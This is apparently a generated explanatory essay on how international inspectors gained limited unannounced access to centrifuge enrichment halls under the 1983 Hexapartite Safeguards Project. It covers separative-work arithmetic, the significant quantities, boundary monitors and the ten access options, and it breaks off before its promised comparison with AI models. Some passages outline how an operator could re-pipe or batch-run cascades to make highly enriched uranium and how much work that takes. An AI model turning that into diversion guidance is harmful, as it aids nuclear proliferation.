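# Limited-frequency unannounced access at gas centrifuge enrichment plants, and whether its terms suit proprietary AI models

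## Centrifuge plants and the inspectors' problem

Limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) is a rule for inspecting plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. It allows international inspectors to enter the centrifuge rooms at short notice a limited number of times a year, under conditions that protect the design of the machines. Six states that owned centrifuge technology agreed on the rule in 1983 with two inspectorates, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The IAEA, based in Vienna, checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, covered 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Euratom runs its own inspections inside its member states. The plants that came under the rule included those of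 the European enrichment company Urenco at Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in Britain and Gronau in Germany.

### From natural uranium to fuel, and past it

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90%. The IAEA classifies enriched uranium below 20% as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched uranium (HEU). An explosive becomes possible in theory at 20%, but the physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calls it hardly practical because the bomb would need so much material.

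The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant must exploit the small difference in their mass. It uses uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas with mild heating. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 1990), a training manual for new IAEA inspectors, describes the process. The gas enters a hollow upright cylinder, the rotor, which spins at very high speed inside an evacuated casing. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall and leave the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slower circulation along the length of the rotor carries the richer gas to one end and the poorer gas to the other, where fixed scoops draw each off.

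A single centrifuge handles little gas and enriches it only slightly. Operators therefore connect many machines side by side to process more gas, and connect these groups one after another to enrich it further, sending the richer stream forward and the poorer stream back. This arrangement is called a cascade, and the room that holds it is the cascade hall. The gas that enters is the feed, the enriched gas that leaves is the product, and the depleted remainder is the tails. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel needs fewer than 20 steps in series but thousands of machines.

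Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The unit depends only on the quantities and concentrations of the three streams, whatever machine does the separating:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. The function V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets purer in either one, so the formula gives how much further the isotopes are separated in the product and tails than in the feed. In Whitaker's example, a plant turns 5.98 kg of natural uranium into 1 kg of product at 3% and 4.98 kg of tails at 0.25%, which takes about 3.8 SWU.

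The same arithmetic has the awkward result that most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb goes into making ordinary reactor fuel. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) puts the work of enriching natural uranium to 5% at about 4,200 SWU, and from 5% to 90% at only about 1,200 more, so the first stage takes more than three quarters of the total. (The paper prints the unit as tonnes SWU, which looks like a slip. By Whitaker's rule of thumb, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 200 SWU, so 5,400 SWU gives 27 kg, roughly one bomb's worth, and 5,400 tonnes would give a thousand times that.) Holdren's figures help to explain the imbalance. A kilogram of 93% uranium starts as 232 kg of natural uranium, and by the time the material reaches 5% the plant has discarded all but about 20 kg, so there is much less left to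 process. He calculates that 71% of the work is done by then, though the exact share depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails.

Commercial plants are very large by this measure. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, puts their usual capacity at a few hundred to several thousand tonnes SWU a year, where a tonne is 1,000 SWU. An expansion that Urenco began at its plant in Eunice, New Mexico, adds 700,000 SWU a year, according to WISE Uranium Project's *Conversion/Enrichment USA*. By the Los Alamos figures, that is enough enrichment work for about 130 bombs a year. An operator who rearranged one hundredth of a 1,000-tonne plant and fed it the plant's own 5% product could in principle do the remaining 1,200 SWU in about six weeks.

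### What inspectors have to detect

Boyer and colleagues list three things that could go wrong at a plant declared to make LEU. The operator could use the plant to make HEU, or remove some of the declared uranium. The operator could also bring in unrecorded uranium, enrich it to an ordinary fuel grade and take it away, so the declared books would still balance.

Inspectors worry most about the production of HEU, because HEU can go straight into a weapon. Stolen or unrecorded LEU also matters, because a secret plant could finish enriching it with a quarter of the work needed to start from natural uranium. The plant could therefore be smaller and easier to hide. LEU can also fuel a reactor that produces plutonium.

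To plan inspections, the IAEA needs figures for how much diverted material it must detect and how soon. The amount is called a significant quantity, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 1.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture and, according to the glossary, should not be confused with critical masses.

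In a booklet on its practice at different kinds of plant, the IAEA (1985) set the time limit, called the timeliness goal, at up to four weeks for unirradiated HEU and twelve months for LEU. Both limits are based roughly on the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, which is one to three weeks for pure HEU compounds and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to below 20%. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, so they are deliberately pessimistic about the time available.

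| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | about one month |
| LEU (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

Inspectors can check for missing declared uranium without entering the cascade hall. They take the stock at the start of a period, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with the stock at the end. This method suits centrifuge plants fairly well because, at any moment, nearly all of the uranium is in large steel cylinders rather than in the machines, and inspectors can count, weigh, sample and seal the cylinders. Unrecorded feed is harder to detect because it is deliberately left out of the calculation, and the 1983 terms did not close that gap.

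HEU production differs in that most of the evidence is in the cascade hall. The operator could re-pipe the cascade so that fewer machines work in parallel and more in series. The other obvious method is to leave the piping largely alone and run the same gas through repeatedly in batches, which requires other points for feeding gas in and drawing it off. An inspector in the hall might notice pipes that do not match the drawings, an extra feed or withdrawal station, or radiation characteristic of HEU. From outside, the inspector has indirect signs, such as an odd ratio of product to tails. The operator may also put everything back before a visit, which the 1985 booklet lists as a method of concealment. The booklet concluded that access to the cascade hall was the best way to verify that a plant makes no HEU.

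### Why operators keep the hall closed

The hall is also where a visitor can learn about the centrifuge. The IAEA gave two reasons for protecting that knowledge, one commercial and one about the spread of weapons. Each reason calls for protection against different people.

Whitaker's comparison of technologies shows the commercial value. A centrifuge plant used about 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, against 2,400 for gaseous diffusion, the older method of forcing the gas through porous barriers. Diffusion still had about 70% of world capacity in 1990. Centrifuge operators compete with each other on the performance of their machines. For a given design, the number of centrifuges a plant needs is proportional to its capacity, so a machine that does twice the work halves the number to build. A company can also sell the technology separately from the enriched uranium. The French firm Areva, for example,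 bought a half share in Urenco's centrifuge technology, without a share in the know-how for running Urenco's plants. On this account, operators need to keep the technology from rival enrichers, including those in friendly states.

The proliferation reason is that a good design would help a government that wants a bomb. Holdren puts a typical modern commercial machine at 50 SWU a year, Iran's oldest machines at 0.8 to 1, and its newest at 6 to 10. A significant quantity of HEU takes 5,400 SWU, so producing it in a year would require about 108 of the commercial machines or more than 5,000 of the oldest Iranian ones. The 108 commercial machines would fit in a modest building. Centrifuges' low electricity use, which appeals to utilities, also makes a secret plant less conspicuous.

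Seeing a centrifuge's casing is not enough to build a working machine, because much of the difficulty lies in the bearings and the strong, light rotor materials, which cannot be identified from the outside. But an observer can see some things and easily infer others. The IAEA already receives a plant's nominal capacity, and anyone who also counted the machines in the hall could calculate the output per machine. That figure would show a rival how far behind it is and a weapons programme what is achievable.

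An inspection meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons could contribute to it if it went badly, because an international body's inspectors come from many countries and take home what they have seen. In practice, inspectors therefore stayed outside the cascade hall. As late as January 1985, the IAEA described its inspections at centrifuge plants as confined to areas beyond the hall, with the new rule agreed but not yet in use.

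### What the model agreement permits

Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA. These agreements follow a model called INFCIRC/153 (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty have no such duty, but they accept inspection at selected plants under voluntary offers. Capenhurst, in the United Kingdom, is therefore inspected under a voluntary offer, while the treaty requires Germany and the Netherlands to accept safeguards at Gronau and Almelo.

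The model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), offers generous protection for secrets. Under paragraph 5 the IAEA must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" it learns through its work. Paragraph 8 limits it to the minimum information it needs. A state may keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. Under paragraph 9 the IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector, although the IAEA's Board can take up repeated refusals that impede inspections. Under paragraph 46 a state may also ask for a separate accounting zone around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, so that inspectors measure what crosses the boundary without examining the step itself.

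Routine inspectors' access is limited to "strategic points" and the plant's records under paragraph 76(c). Paragraph 116 defines a strategic point as a location, selected when the IAEA examines the plant's design information, where inspectors can obtain and verify the information they need under normal conditions, in combination with the other strategic points. The points are listed in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed document that the IAEA and the state negotiate. For access beyond the list, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, but it must first consult the state and normally needs its agreement. If they disagree, the matter can go to the Board or to arbitration. This procedure suits cases of suspicion, but it is a poor way to give routine reassurance about a plant that nobody suspects.

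The model agreement also limits inspections. They must be as few, short and light as effective safeguards permit (paragraph 78), and paragraph 80 sets a yearly ceiling. For a plant handling uranium enriched to no more than 5%, the ceiling is 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 × E, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms" (for enriched uranium, the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment). A 1,000-tonne plant making 3% fuel produces about 230 tonnes of uranium a year, or 207 effective kilograms (230,000 × 0.03²), which gives a ceiling of roughly 183 inspector-days. The 1985 booklet gives about 180 for a plant of this size, and its example of a full year's inspections, including hall visits, uses only 116. The ceiling therefore left inspectors enough time, and their problem was getting access to the hall.

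A plant handling uranium enriched above 5% is subject to an inspection allowance of at least 450 inspector-days and gets 24 hours' notice of a routine visit, while a plant at or below 5% gets a week's notice. This distinction suits checks on declared material, but the chief concern at a centrifuge plant is undeclared material, and a week gives the operator a long time to remove evidence of it. Whitaker puts the time a centrifuge cascade needs to reach steady operation at less than an hour, compared with weeks for gaseous diffusion, although re-piping would take longer.

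Paragraph 84 remedies that by permitting the IAEA to carry out "a portion of the routine inspections" without advance notice, as a supplementary measure and on the principle of random sampling. The IAEA must take account of the operating programme supplied by the state and, whenever practicable, tell the state the general periods in which it expects to make announced and unannounced visits. It must also try to minimise practical difficulties for the operator. The state may send its own people with the inspectors, as long as they cause no delay.

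The treaty that applies the model in the Netherlands and West Germany, Tractatenblad's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark* (1973) in the Dutch treaty series, leaves Euratom's own inspection system in place and has the IAEA verify its findings, partly through independent measurements. It repeats the secrecy clauses almost word for word and requires both Euratom and the states to consent to the choice of IAEA inspectors. But a technology holder still faced two bodies of inspectors with a claim to see the plant.

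Inspectors thus had a legal right to arrive unannounced well before 1983, but on routine visits they could go only to the strategic points. If none of these points lay inside the cascade hall, an inspector who arrived unannounced at Almelo would have had no right to enter the hall. The model agreement left the IAEA and the states to negotiate whether to put strategic points inside the hall, and on what conditions.

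## Reaching agreement, 1980 to 1983

### The refusal at Almelo

Centrifuges were running at Almelo long before anyone decided whether international inspectors could see them. Two pilot plants started there in 1972, one Dutch and one German, each with a capacity of 25 tonnes SWU a year, according to *The development and experience of safeguards* (1987), a paper on inspection at the Urenco plants. A joint plant with a capacity of 200 tonnes SWU a year followed on the same site. Each pilot plant could in principle have enriched enough uranium for four bombs a year.

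Euratom inspected the site first. The IAEA followed once its safeguards agreement with Euratom and the member states without nuclear weapons took effect. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview filmed for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, Demetrius Perricos of the IAEA recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant and its staff refused. In his words, "All hell breaks loose." The inspector he names, Ken Sanders, had come from the US Department of Energy, which was planning its own centrifuge plant. Perricos does not give the operator's reasons, but a European company had an obvious commercial reason to keep even an honest inspector with that background out of the centrifuge hall.

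Perricos says that inspectors were free to work outside the halls, but that from there they could not give assurance that the plant had diverted nothing or had enriched nothing to a higher level. Material balance figures support him on enrichment. A 1,000-tonne plant making 3% fuel produces about 6,900 kg of uranium-235 a year in its product. If the operator used recorded uranium to make HEU, the loss of one significant quantity would be a discrepancy of less than 0.4%. Inspectors would also have to find it within about a month, and an annual balance could come eleven months too late. Uranium that the operator never recorded would not appear in the balance.

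Opening the Dutch halls also concerned Britain and West Germany, because an inspector who saw the Dutch machines would learn something about theirs. The three countries had agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuge enrichment together and to follow a common policy on what to classify. They had also declared in the treaty that appropriate international safeguards would apply, so they were committed to both secrecy and inspection.

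There was also friction between the two inspectorates. Neither wanted to rely wholly on the other, but separate inspections of every sensitive plant would have doubled the intrusion. They settled on joint teams, which the Council of the European Communities approved in September 1977. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) sets out how these teams would work at British plants, including enrichment plants. The inspectors would divide the tasks and give both organisations identical copies of the data, so that each could reach its own conclusion. Requests to the operator would normally go through the Euratom inspector. The Commission called the underlying compromises "delicate". To avoid reopening them, it wrote a new text for Britain instead of revising the 1971 and 1972 rules for calculating inspection effort. The agreement on joint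 teams settled who would inspect, but it did not give inspectors access to the cascade halls.

### What the governments disagreed about

The refusal might have remained a local dispute if governments had agreed on what inspectors were supposed to do. Mark Walker, a researcher at Princeton, researched the subject in American, British and German archives. The Belfer Center's notice of his Harvard seminar, *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards*, lists three issues that deadlocked the talks of the 1970s: how much effort inspectors should spend, where they could go, and whether the IAEA had any role in verifying undeclared material and activities.

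The last of these was the hardest, because it concerned the purpose of safeguards. West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should address undeclared material or activities at all, according to J. Christian Kessler, who served on the American delegation in 1982 and 1983. His *Technical Negotiations in a Political Environment* (Nonproliferation Review, 2013) is one of the few studies of the negotiations.

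Either side could find support in the model agreement. It covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, which presumably includes material the state has failed to report. But its routine procedures start from the state's own reports, and an inspector who suspects something unreported is supposed to use the slower procedure for special inspections. A centrifuge plant and its ordinary product are declared, but any HEU made there in secret would not be. A government could therefore accept inspection of the plant and still maintain that routine inspections did not include looking for HEU in the cascade hall.

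The argument would also have affected countries unequally. West Germany and Japan were bound by treaty to accept safeguards, so a general duty to look for undeclared activity would have applied to inspections there. The United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no such obligation, so it was asking other countries to accept more searching inspections than it was bound to undergo.

American policy in the late 1970s made the request look worse. In October 1976, President Ford had announced that reprocessing spent fuel to recover plutonium should not go ahead unless the world could overcome the risk of proliferation. The United States then promoted the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large multinational study of civil nuclear technologies. Kessler writes that other governments wondered whether the Americans wanted to evaluate enrichment and reprocessing or to stop countries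 without nuclear weapons from using them. A government with that suspicion could easily see tougher inspections at centrifuge plants as another attempt to make the plants impractical. At first it was doubtful whether the other governments would even agree to talk.

Meanwhile the number of plants was growing. Japan built a centrifuge plant at Ningyo-toge in 1979 and had to apply safeguards from the day it started. Ishida and Nakashima, who worked for the plant's operator, recall that combining effective inspection with the protection of sensitive information was "extremely difficult". The United States was planning a much larger plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. Other operators could cite as a precedent whatever the inspectors accepted at Almelo.

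### Six states, two inspectorates and their teams

The parties most directly concerned resolved the impasse by negotiating separately, about gas centrifuge plants alone. In November 1980 the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia joined the IAEA and Euratom in creating the Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP), named for the six states.

Each of the six governments held centrifuge technology, so each had something to lose from a careless inspection. They also shared an interest in keeping the technology from spreading further. (In 1984, the year after the talks ended, exporting countries added specific centrifuge components to the list of goods whose sale should trigger safeguards. Until then the list had named only complete assemblies.) The inspectorates also took part, so any agreed terms would already have the consent of the people who had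 to use them. States without centrifuges were absent, although they too had an interest in knowing that nobody was making HEU in these plants.

The participants divided the work among teams. Team 3 dealt with verifying the material balance and Team 4 with access to the cascades. This division was useful because inspectors already knew how to weigh and sample cylinders, so Team 3 could proceed with that while Team 4 debated access. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American contribution to Team 4, shows how that team divided its subject. The team's first task covered the possible reasons for entering a cascade hall. Its second was to develop inspection strategies with different degrees of access, leaving approaches that needed no access until later.

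The American paper, a study of access options for the Portsmouth plant, is dated April 1981, five months into the project. By then the participants had developed methods for comparing options, but Gordon and colleagues warned that nobody had yet established whether their strategies would work. They expected cost and the possible leakage of technology to affect both the degree and the frequency of access. The point about frequency matters for what came later, because parties who can negotiate the number of visits have something to bargain over besides whether to allow access at all.

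The same paper mentions that the United States had already given the other participants a full description of its planned plant. This was a notable concession from a government whose motives the others distrusted, and it gave the teams a real design to work on.

The project ended in the first months of 1983, but the exact date is uncertain. Some accounts give 4 February and others March. Joerg Menzel, who led the US delegation and edited the project's published report, writes in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1984) that the participants reached their conclusion after two and a half years of study. Counting from November 1980 would put the end in about May 1983, so his figure is probably rounded. Kessler dates the negotiations from 1979, evidently to include the effort to get them started. Perricos remembers negotiating the HSP in 1985, but he also says that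 he took over from a colleague when the agreement had to be put into effect, and the date fits that later work better.

### The quarrel inside Urenco

The three Urenco governments shared a company, a technology and a classification policy, and they tried to enter the talks with a single position. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found that they nevertheless had great difficulty agreeing during the first year, and that the attempt caused considerable tension and sometimes failed altogether.

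By late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would carry out threats to make their own deal with the inspectors. The deal, a facility attachment for Almelo, would have gone against both partners' positions. Each plant has its own facility attachment, in which the parties record the strategic points and the inspections to be carried out there.

Their alarm was understandable. The plant stood on Dutch soil, under safeguards the Netherlands was obliged to accept, so a Dutch signature would have mattered. But the machines used knowledge that belonged to all three countries. An attachment for Almelo would also have given the IAEA an example to show the British and the Germans when it negotiated over their plants.

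Walker worked from documents released by the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, but not by the Netherlands. His account is therefore good evidence of what the British and West German governments feared, but weaker evidence of what the Dutch intended. The Dutch may have threatened to sign alone mainly to hurry the others along.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on policy

The separate deal did not come about, and the eight participants agreed on a common approach. According to Menzel, they concluded that LFUA offered the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in states party to the treaty.

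The participants had still not agreed about undeclared activities. Kessler observes that they accepted specific measures even where the approach "implied a policy consensus where none existed". For example, if an inspector walks through a hall and compares the pipework with the drawings, an American official could describe the visit as a search for secret HEU production, while a West German official could describe it as a check on the design information that the state had supplied for a declared plant. The governments had to agree on what the inspector would do, but they could keep their own views of its purpose.

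The Americans seem to have gained more in substance. Ishida and Nakashima, writing from the Japanese side, say that the unannounced visits were meant to detect misuse of the plant to make highly enriched uranium, which is undeclared activity in the ordinary sense. West Germany and Japan kept the principle. They had accepted the search at one type of plant, a limited number of times a year, and had conceded nothing about reactors, fuel factories or the rest of their territory. The project's narrow scope made that possible, because the same concession in a general negotiation about safeguards would have committed them to far more.

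Kessler presents the talks as a lesson for other technical problems in politically charged settings, where the parties may not agree even on their objectives. The participants first agreed to negotiate and then agreed on particular measures, without waiting to settle policy at either step. Kessler also gives some weight to trust. The delegations built enough of it early in the project to work together, but it was still fragile in the mid-1980s, when the United States and the IAEA negotiated the facility attachment for Portsmouth.

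Walker's archival work gives a less orderly picture of the talks than a member of one delegation might, who may remember them as a success of method. The Belfer Center notice describes the HSP as a technical forum meant to help technology holders and inspectorates agree "once and for all", but adds that the participants settled some contentious issues, including cascade access, largely by political compromise. In support of this, *The development and experience of safeguards* reported in 1987 that measuring enrichment inside the cascade halls still presented problems, and that experts disagreed about whether a quick and reliable method was achievable. The engineers had narrowed the choices and worked out what each would involve, but they had not found an instrument that settled the dispute. The governments then struck a bargain over how much access to allow.

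The two accounts are compatible, but they lead to different advice. If technical work alone had resolved the disagreement, negotiators elsewhere should hire good engineers and wait. Walker's evidence suggests that the engineers' work was necessary but that the governments also had to make concessions. Leaving the purpose unsettled also means the parties have no agreed principle to apply in cases their text does not cover.

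### Why the nuclear-weapon states had to accept the same terms

All six states gave diplomatic commitments to adopt the approach at their present and future centrifuge plants. Two of them, the United States and the United Kingdom, had nuclear weapons.

The commitment mattered because of its effect on the other countries. Inspecting American and British plants does very little to detect bomb-making, since both countries could make HEU for weapons openly. But without the commitment, West German, Dutch and Japanese operators would have had to admit international inspectors, some of them perhaps American or British, while their American and British competitors admitted none, so only they would have risked losing commercial secrets. The commitment also gave the United States a reason to care about the details, because any overly intrusive rule would apply at Portsmouth too, and it partly answered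 the suspicion that the Americans were designing inspections to hold back other countries' industries.

The United Kingdom's voluntary-offer safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, which came into force in August 1978, was a precedent. The European Commission took care with the supporting documents to ensure that "similar safeguards" would apply in Britain and in neighbouring states under similar conditions. The corresponding American agreement took effect in December 1980, a month after the HSP began.

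The equality was still incomplete. Under the British arrangements, the government listed the plants open to safeguards, and the IAEA made its own list of those it would inspect. The European Commission noted that both lists were unilateral acts outside the agreed text, so a nuclear-weapon state's promise depended more on its continuing goodwill than a promise by the Netherlands did. But the promise covered future plants, and a government that broke it would have given every other technology holder an excuse to do the same.

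### Whether Urenco was worth the delay

Walker thinks the stronger argument is that the three-nation collaboration was valuable in itself as a barrier to proliferation, and that together with the limited access worked out in the HSP it did more good than anything the Dutch would have negotiated alone. He also considers the argument that the collaboration delayed a solution, because the Netherlands might have reached terms for Almelo sooner if it had not had to get two partners to agree.

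There is fairly direct evidence of delay. Almelo had been operating since 1972, but in January 1985 IAEA inspectors were still working outside its halls. The Dutch threat of late 1981 suggests that a separate agreement was at least conceivable more than a year before the HSP finished. But Urenco is unlikely to explain most of the delay. The dispute over undeclared activities set West Germany and Japan against the United States, and it would have existed even if the three European governments had never formed a company. Japan ran Ningyo-toge without any multinational partners and found the conflict between secrecy and inspection just as hard to resolve.

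Walker's preferred judgement is harder to test because it depends on a comparison with something that never happened. Joint ownership plausibly made misuse less likely. A Dutch government that wanted to make HEU at Almelo would have had to hide it from British and West German partners who understood the machines better than any inspector did. This also makes the delay less harmful, because two other governments had a close interest in the site during the years without access to the halls. Their presence did not fully replace inspection, though, because the partners were allies with a common commercial interest, and a country outside the arrangement had no particular reason to trust their assurances.

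The better argument for waiting is that the result applied more widely. A Dutch facility attachment would have opened one site and bound nobody else, and it might have caused a breach with the two governments whose technology was inside. The HSP produced terms that all six technology holders undertook to apply at home. That seems worth a few more years of uncertainty at Almelo, where nobody seriously expected a bomb programme. Walker nevertheless warns that multilateral organisations can complicate such negotiations, and the year the three governments spent arguing among themselves is a fair example.

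## Choosing how much access to grant

### Inspecting from the boundary

Inspectors who are not allowed into the cascade hall can instead check whatever crosses the plant's boundary. An IAEA working group called for methods of doing this in June 1972 because it assumed that operators would normally refuse entry to the cascades. The Los Alamos laboratory in the United States spent the next three years developing instruments, using the pilot plants at Almelo and Capenhurst as its model. *Perimeter Safeguards Techniques for Uranium Enrichment Plants* (Fehlau and Chambers, 1981) gives the full results, which were published only after a planned plant at Portsmouth had revived interest in them.

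Some of the instruments did well. A walk-through doorway monitor had a 50% chance of detecting a 30-gram cylinder of HEU carried past its weakest spot, and gave about one false alarm per 4,000 passages. Anyone removing a significant quantity in pieces of that size would have needed about 900 trips. A monitor for loading docks could detect about 3 kg of unshielded natural uranium being brought in, and an operator making HEU from unrecorded feed would have to bring in tonnes of it. Los Alamos never tried the dock monitor at a working plant.

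A centrifuge plant regularly sends out broken machines for repair and contaminated parts for disposal, and inspectors may not open the boxes because the contents would reveal the design. Los Alamos tried seven ways of finding HEU in a closed box. Gamma-ray counting failed if the box contained shielding. X-rays revealed uranium cubes as small as one gram but also showed the centrifuge parts clearly. Neutron radiography took about 250 hours per exposure. Fehlau and Chambers judged none of the seven entirely satisfactory for an unattended monitor. Moving the inspection to the boundary had not removed the conflict with secrecy, because an instrument that can penetrate shielding can usually image the machine too.

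Boundary monitoring also works only if inspectors know every route across the boundary, because an operator could bypass a monitored doorway by adding a second door. Fehlau and Chambers concluded that their monitors would be effective only if inspectors had another way to make sure there were no undeclared routes.

Tape, Baker and colleagues (1979), in *Selected Nondestructive Assay Instrumentation for an International Safeguards System*, argued that an operator who has reconfigured a large centrifuge plant can begin drawing off HEU in less than a day. If the operator also defeats the accounting and the boundary checks, production can continue with little chance of discovery, and evidence from the plant's waste may come too late for other governments to respond. Tape and colleagues therefore wanted to detect HEU while the cascades were making it.

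They proposed large arrays of neutron detectors, either inside the hall or on its roof. Uranium hexafluoride emits more neutrons as enrichment rises, because the process also concentrates uranium-234, whose radiation knocks neutrons out of the fluorine. By Fehlau and Chambers's figures, uranium at 3% emits about three times as many neutrons per gram as natural uranium. But centrifuges hold very little gas. The Los Alamos model assumed 40 kg under a roof of 2,100 square metres, so the signal was faint against the background. Each detector would also average over its part of the hall, so a few machines making HEU in one corner might barely change its reading. Tape and colleagues called the idea very attractive on paper but said much of it remained unproven.

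### From 290 combinations to ten candidates

Team 4 of the HSP therefore started with two approaches. One kept inspectors out and had known gaps, while the other was untried and might require letting them in. Gordon and colleagues tried to lay out the options between these two systematically for the Portsmouth plant.

They first considered what an inspector could learn inside a cascade building that was not visible from outside. Access was clearly useful for detecting production of highly enriched uranium (HEU), but less so for detecting unrecorded production of low-enriched uranium (LEU). A cascade enriching unrecorded uranium to an ordinary fuel grade runs as usual, so the inspector could only hope to notice surplus cylinders or equipment. Access did not help at all with catching material as it left the site.

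From this they derived three inspection objectives: to confirm that no HEU was present, to check that the recorded LEU stocks were correct and complete, and to check that the design information and reported operating conditions were too.

Next came the instruments. A small group at Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge enrichment plant for the US government, made the selection after talking to specialists at three national laboratories. The group dropped several ideas, such as putting tracers into the gas to check how the pipes were connected, and kept gas sampling only as a supplement. That left five types of fixed radiation monitor and seven types of portable one. A fixed monitor could be used in three ways, depending on whether the inspectorate or the operator installed and maintained it. A portable monitor could be used in two, by the inspector or by the plant's staff. The paper considered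 each of these in five parts of the building and for two of the objectives, which gives the total:

(5 × 3 + 7 × 2) × 5 × 2 = 290 combinations

This calculation omits one objective, the check on design information. None of the radiation instruments could be used for that check, and the only method the group had selected for it was visual inspection. Gordon and colleagues assumed that any inspector who got inside would look around, so they did not count visual inspection as a separate option.

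They then sorted the 290 and found 171 irrelevant, often for simple physical reasons. For example, a monitor designed to clamp onto a cascade pipe has no use on the roof, where there are no pipes. Another 26 were impracticable and nine were ineffective. That left 84 methods, of which 77 could serve as the basis of an inspection and seven could only supplement one.

Grouping the 84 by location and by who handled the instruments produced 14 strategies. Some of these gave inspectors nearly the same access. For example, an inspectorate allowed onto the roof might as well use both fixed and portable monitors there. Merging such pairs left eight strategies, and the paper added two that combined fixed monitors with portable instruments, making ten. The table lists them roughly from most to least intrusive.

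| Candidate | Estimated entry by inspectors |
|---|---|
| Inspectors carry portable instruments around the hall floor and utility bays | weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors use both fixed and portable instruments on the hall floor and in the utility bays | quarterly |
| Inspectors install fixed monitors on the hall floor and in the utility bays | quarterly to annually |
| Inspectors use portable instruments from the overhead crane | weekly to monthly |
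| Inspectors use both fixed and portable instruments in the crane bays | quarterly |
| Inspectors install fixed monitors in the crane bays | quarterly to annually |
| Operator installs or carries the instruments on the hall floor and in the utility bays, with devices to prove their location | little or none in normal use |
| Operator installs or carries the instruments in the crane bays, while cameras watch | little or none in normal use |
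| Inspectors place gamma monitors in ports in the end walls | little or none in normal use |
| Inspectors place monitors on the roof | little or none in normal use |

How often inspectors need to visit depends on the instrument. A portable detector measures only while an inspector is using it, so a scheme that depends on one needs frequent visits at short notice. A fixed monitor keeps recording after the inspector leaves, so visits serve mainly to maintain it and check for tampering. Inspectors can bring a portable detector on those visits and learn more without seeing much more of the technology, which was the argument for the combined strategies.

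Most of the 290 combinations were never serious options, so the number makes the exercise look more thorough than it was. The exercise was valuable because an appendix gave a reason for each classification. A West German or Japanese engineer who distrusted the result could find the specific judgement to dispute, which was useful among governments that suspected one another's motives.

### What each part of the building would reveal

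The grading of locations depended on the Portsmouth design, which called for eight process buildings, each more than 200 metres long, with a central aisle for moving centrifuges. Each building would hold eight groups of six cascades, four groups on each side of the aisle. Gordon and colleagues compared what a visitor to each area might learn about the technology with what an inspector could establish there.

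The hall floor scored highest for both usefulness and exposure. An inspector there could put a detector against a centrifuge or a pipe and see how the machines were connected, but would be standing among the rows of centrifuges and the modules of valves, cables and instruments between them. The paper treated the floor as one area because all the corridors would be about equally useful and revealing.

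Gordon and colleagues saw no substantial reason to admit inspectors to just the utility bays at the ends of the building, and offered access to them only together with the hall floor. The bays held vacuum pumps, heat exchangers and chemical traps for stray uranium hexafluoride, some of which could reveal important technology. No HEU could be produced there, and measurements on the pipes and traps would only supplement evidence from elsewhere. The builders would also have had to build a long, high wall to stop visitors to the bays from seeing into the cascades.

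Access to the crane bays above the machines was a more promising compromise. Staff would take the inspector up to an overhead crane, perhaps by a covered stairway, and drive it wherever the inspector asked. Special handling equipment could lower a gamma detector onto a chosen centrifuge. This would expose less than a walk on the floor, but it would tie up a crane the operator needed for moving machines, and readings from that height might be too weak for some instruments. The bays also suited fixed monitors, because four to eight cameras could cover all the cranes in a building.

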